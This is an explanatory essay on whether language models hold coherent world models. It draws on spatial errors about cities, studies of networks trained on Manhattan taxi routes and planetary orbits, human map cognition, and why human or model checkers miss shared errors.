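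If word associations are part of a person's cognitive map, finding them in a model would show only that the model may have one component of a human map and lack another. It would not show that the model has no map.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams takes a stricter view. He argues that a model's activations represent places only if their match with real places helps explain why the model succeeds at its task. Matches between a network and the world are easy to find, and some are side effects. The activations might match the layout of the world only because they match the statistics of language, which in turn match the world.

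Whether a model's answer counts as an error depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but it correctly predicts what people write, which is all that next-token prediction rewards.

The same reasoning applies to Toronto. If most writers wrongly put it north of Portland, a model that does the same has succeeded at predicting text. An inherited error would suggest that the model reproduces what people write even where it is false. A shared-structure error wouldn't suggest this, because it could arise even if nobody had written anything false about Toronto.

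### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) is the best-known evidence that a network can give good answers without a coherent world model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues generated turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides, then trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. The networks did very well on ordinary measures. Nearly all their turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of places.

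Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the routes implied. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when they could not otherwise fit a route. The map for the network trained on random walks included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much cleaner map, so occasional errors could not explain how messy the network's map was.

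In the next test, the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with other legal turns while it was giving directions, then checked whether it still reached the destination along real streets. They didn't close any streets, though the test is easy to misdescribe that way.

| Chance of replacing each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
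| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network that was very good at finding the shortest routes could hardly handle detours. The published picture of the tangled map came from a different network, which handled detours well until they were very frequent. It is a mistake to treat these two results as if they came from one network.

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the network trained on random walks had a faithful street map after all. They could reliably identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its activations. When they edited the network's internal position to a different intersection, its next turn was right for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent after similar edits with random intersections. They also found an internal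 signal for the direction of the destination. Without this signal, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The network's mistakes came mostly from losing track of the current intersection. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activation. On unusually long rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's signal can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, but success in a harsh version of the detour test rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

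The original diagnosis may well be right, however, for the network trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of its intersections. In the 2024 study, a probe identified the network's current intersection 91 percent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since busy intersections count for more in an average over rides, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

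Beckmann and colleagues could also read latitude and longitude from the representations of intersections, with an R² of 0.99, but even this very thorough study did not show that the network uses these coordinates.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) tried to train more coherent networks in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They had networks predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, so that the internal state would summarise everything in the past that matters for what comes next. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this raised the share of streets that a probe could recover from 82 to 95 percent, but success with detours rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent, so a better map evidently does not guarantee much better navigation. The taxi rides remain a common benchmark for such methods and are also used in *Toward Consistent World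 Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test of coherence by asking a network a new kind of question. The network had accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. But after they trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, its answers implied a law of gravity quite unlike Newton's, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems. The network seems to have learned rules for predicting planets' paths without learning the physics that produces them.

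Researchers could adapt this test to geography. They could invent a property that holds for every place north of 44.5 degrees, train a model on a few dozen labeled cities without stating the rule, and then ask it about Toronto and Portland, Oregon. A model that generalized by latitude would assign the property to Portland, while one that generalized by country would assign it to Toronto.

The taxi and planet networks learned from directions and coordinates, not prose, so their errors are evidence of what can go wrong in this kind of training, but not of faults in a chatbot's geography. The 2024 study also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further statements after either set. GPT-4 scored only 0.21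 out of 1 on a test of this.

### Distorted maps are still maps

A model that always ordered places by country first and by latitude second would put every Canadian city north of every city in the United States. Many of its answers would be wrong, but they would never contradict one another, because a single map could fit them all. So even pure hierarchical bias is not a sign of incoherence.

Finding a contradiction requires at least three cities. Portland is slightly north of Minneapolis, which is north of Toronto. Suppose we ask two models which city in each pair is farther north.

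| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farther north, Toronto or Portland? | Portland | Toronto | Toronto |
| Farther north, Portland or Minneapolis? | Portland | Portland | Portland |
| Farther north, Minneapolis or Toronto? | Minneapolis | Toronto | Minneapolis |

Model A gets only one answer right, but its answers fit a map on which Toronto is too far north. Model B would score higher on accuracy because it gets two right, even though no map fits all three of its answers.

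People's spatial judgments are not fully coherent either. The students at Arizona State gave different distances depending on which building the question started from, and Tversky doubted that people's errors fit any single map. Psychologists disagree about whether human spatial memory is more like a map or a network. If it is like a map, each place has a position in a common frame, so a person can work out the direction between any two places. If it is like a network, people remember places and the links between them, perhaps with a rough distance or turn attached to each link, and the links can be inconsistent with one another.

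The Stanford students who drew a 60-degree corner as a right angle show how such a disagreement could arise. A resident of a triangular block with three such corners might remember each one as a right angle. The remembered angles would add up to 270 degrees, but the angles of a triangle on a flat map add up to 180, so nobody could draw the block that way with straight sides. The resident could still walk around it without getting lost.

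The asymmetric distance estimates seem to support the idea that people store spatial knowledge as a network, or at least that they work out answers as they go. But the maps that Tversky's students drew were more accurate, which suggests that people can make their knowledge more coherent when a task requires it.

Evidence from the brain doesn't clearly favour one view. Rats have place cells, each most active when the animal is in a particular location. As Williams explains, cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, and several models of route planning use these connections to find the shortest path. This arrangement mirrors the layout of the surroundings, as a map does, but it does so through links between places.

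Many people would have no world model of their own town if a world model had to be accurate everywhere or consistent enough to draw as a single map. Misplacing Toronto is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks one. The taxi network trained on shortest routes gives much stronger grounds for doubt. Changing one turn in a hundred made nearly a third of its routes fail, whereas most people who know a town can cope with one wrong turn.

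### Similar mistakes, different processes

It is just as easy to read too much into a humanlike error. How far the error should change one's mind depends on how likely it would have been otherwise:

odds after the error = odds before × P(error if the process is humanlike) ÷ P(error if it isn't)

To take invented figures, suppose a model that infers a city's location from its country's, as people do, would put Toronto northeast of Portland 90 percent of the time, and a model that merely tends to output the word "northeast" would do so 80 percent of the time. The error would then be about 1.1 times as likely (0.9/0.8) under the humanlike explanation, so it would be very weak evidence for that explanation.

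Shared-structure errors are especially weak evidence that people and models use the same process. The category-adjustment formula shows that grouping places by region is a sensible response to poor information, and even a linear probe can pull cities' estimated positions towards their country's average. The resemblance between people and models may therefore reflect the problem they both face more than how either solves it.

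When a language model makes the same spatial error as people, the cause can't always be the same. If Tversky is right that students put Rome south of Philadelphia because they line up shapes on a map, a model trained only on text would have to make the same mistake some other way, perhaps by learning it from the writing of people who had looked at maps.

Stronger evidence would come from testing whether people and models respond alike when the conditions change. Researchers could give a model the few true latitudes that Friedman and Brown gave people, and see whether its estimates change for the same regions as people's did. They could also ask it to answer as if from the east or west coast, and see whether it exaggerates nearby distances as people do. A preference for "northeast" would not produce either pattern.

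Even a close match would leave some doubt, because a model could have learned how people answer such questions without using their method. Similarly, the orbit network predicted the planets' positions in line with Newton's laws but got the force that moves them wrong.

### Mistakes that a human checker will miss

The cause of an error affects how likely people are to notice it. If a model puts Brest in Champagne, anyone who knows France will object. But 78 percent of Tversky's students put Rome south of Philadelphia, and only 10 percent put it to the north. If a model had made the same mistake, most of those students, checking from memory, would probably have agreed with it.

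Asking more people can make this worse. Suppose that three people check the claim separately, and that each has a 78 percent chance of being wrong and is otherwise right. The chance that at least two of them are wrong is

0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 ≈ 0.88

A majority vote helps only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

People who check a model's answers from memory can miss inherited and shared-structure errors because they make the same mistakes. They usually don't make errors like a lost minus sign, which is a learning artifact, but they may still miss one if they don't know the place. With a scoring artifact, the question or the answer key needs checking.

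The same blind spot could affect training. After a model learns to predict text, companies often train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Williams points out that this rewards answers for what they mean, not just for being likely text. But if raters don't know the true answer about Toronto and rely on memory instead of looking it up, they may prefer the familiar mistake, and the extra training would strengthen it.

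A second language model can't independently check the first either, because it has probably learned from much of the same text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 all gave the same answer about Toronto, which was wrong according to the original answer key, and their agreement did not make it more reliable.

Measured data avoids the problem. To check which of two cities is farther north, one can compare their latitudes in a geographic database. To check a distance, one can calculate the straight-line distance from the coordinates or look up the road distance, depending on which the question means. The coordinates should not come from the model's recall, which may be too imprecise for close pairs. Checking is worthwhile even when the answer seems obvious, as it does to most people who wrongly think that all of Canada is north of Oregon.
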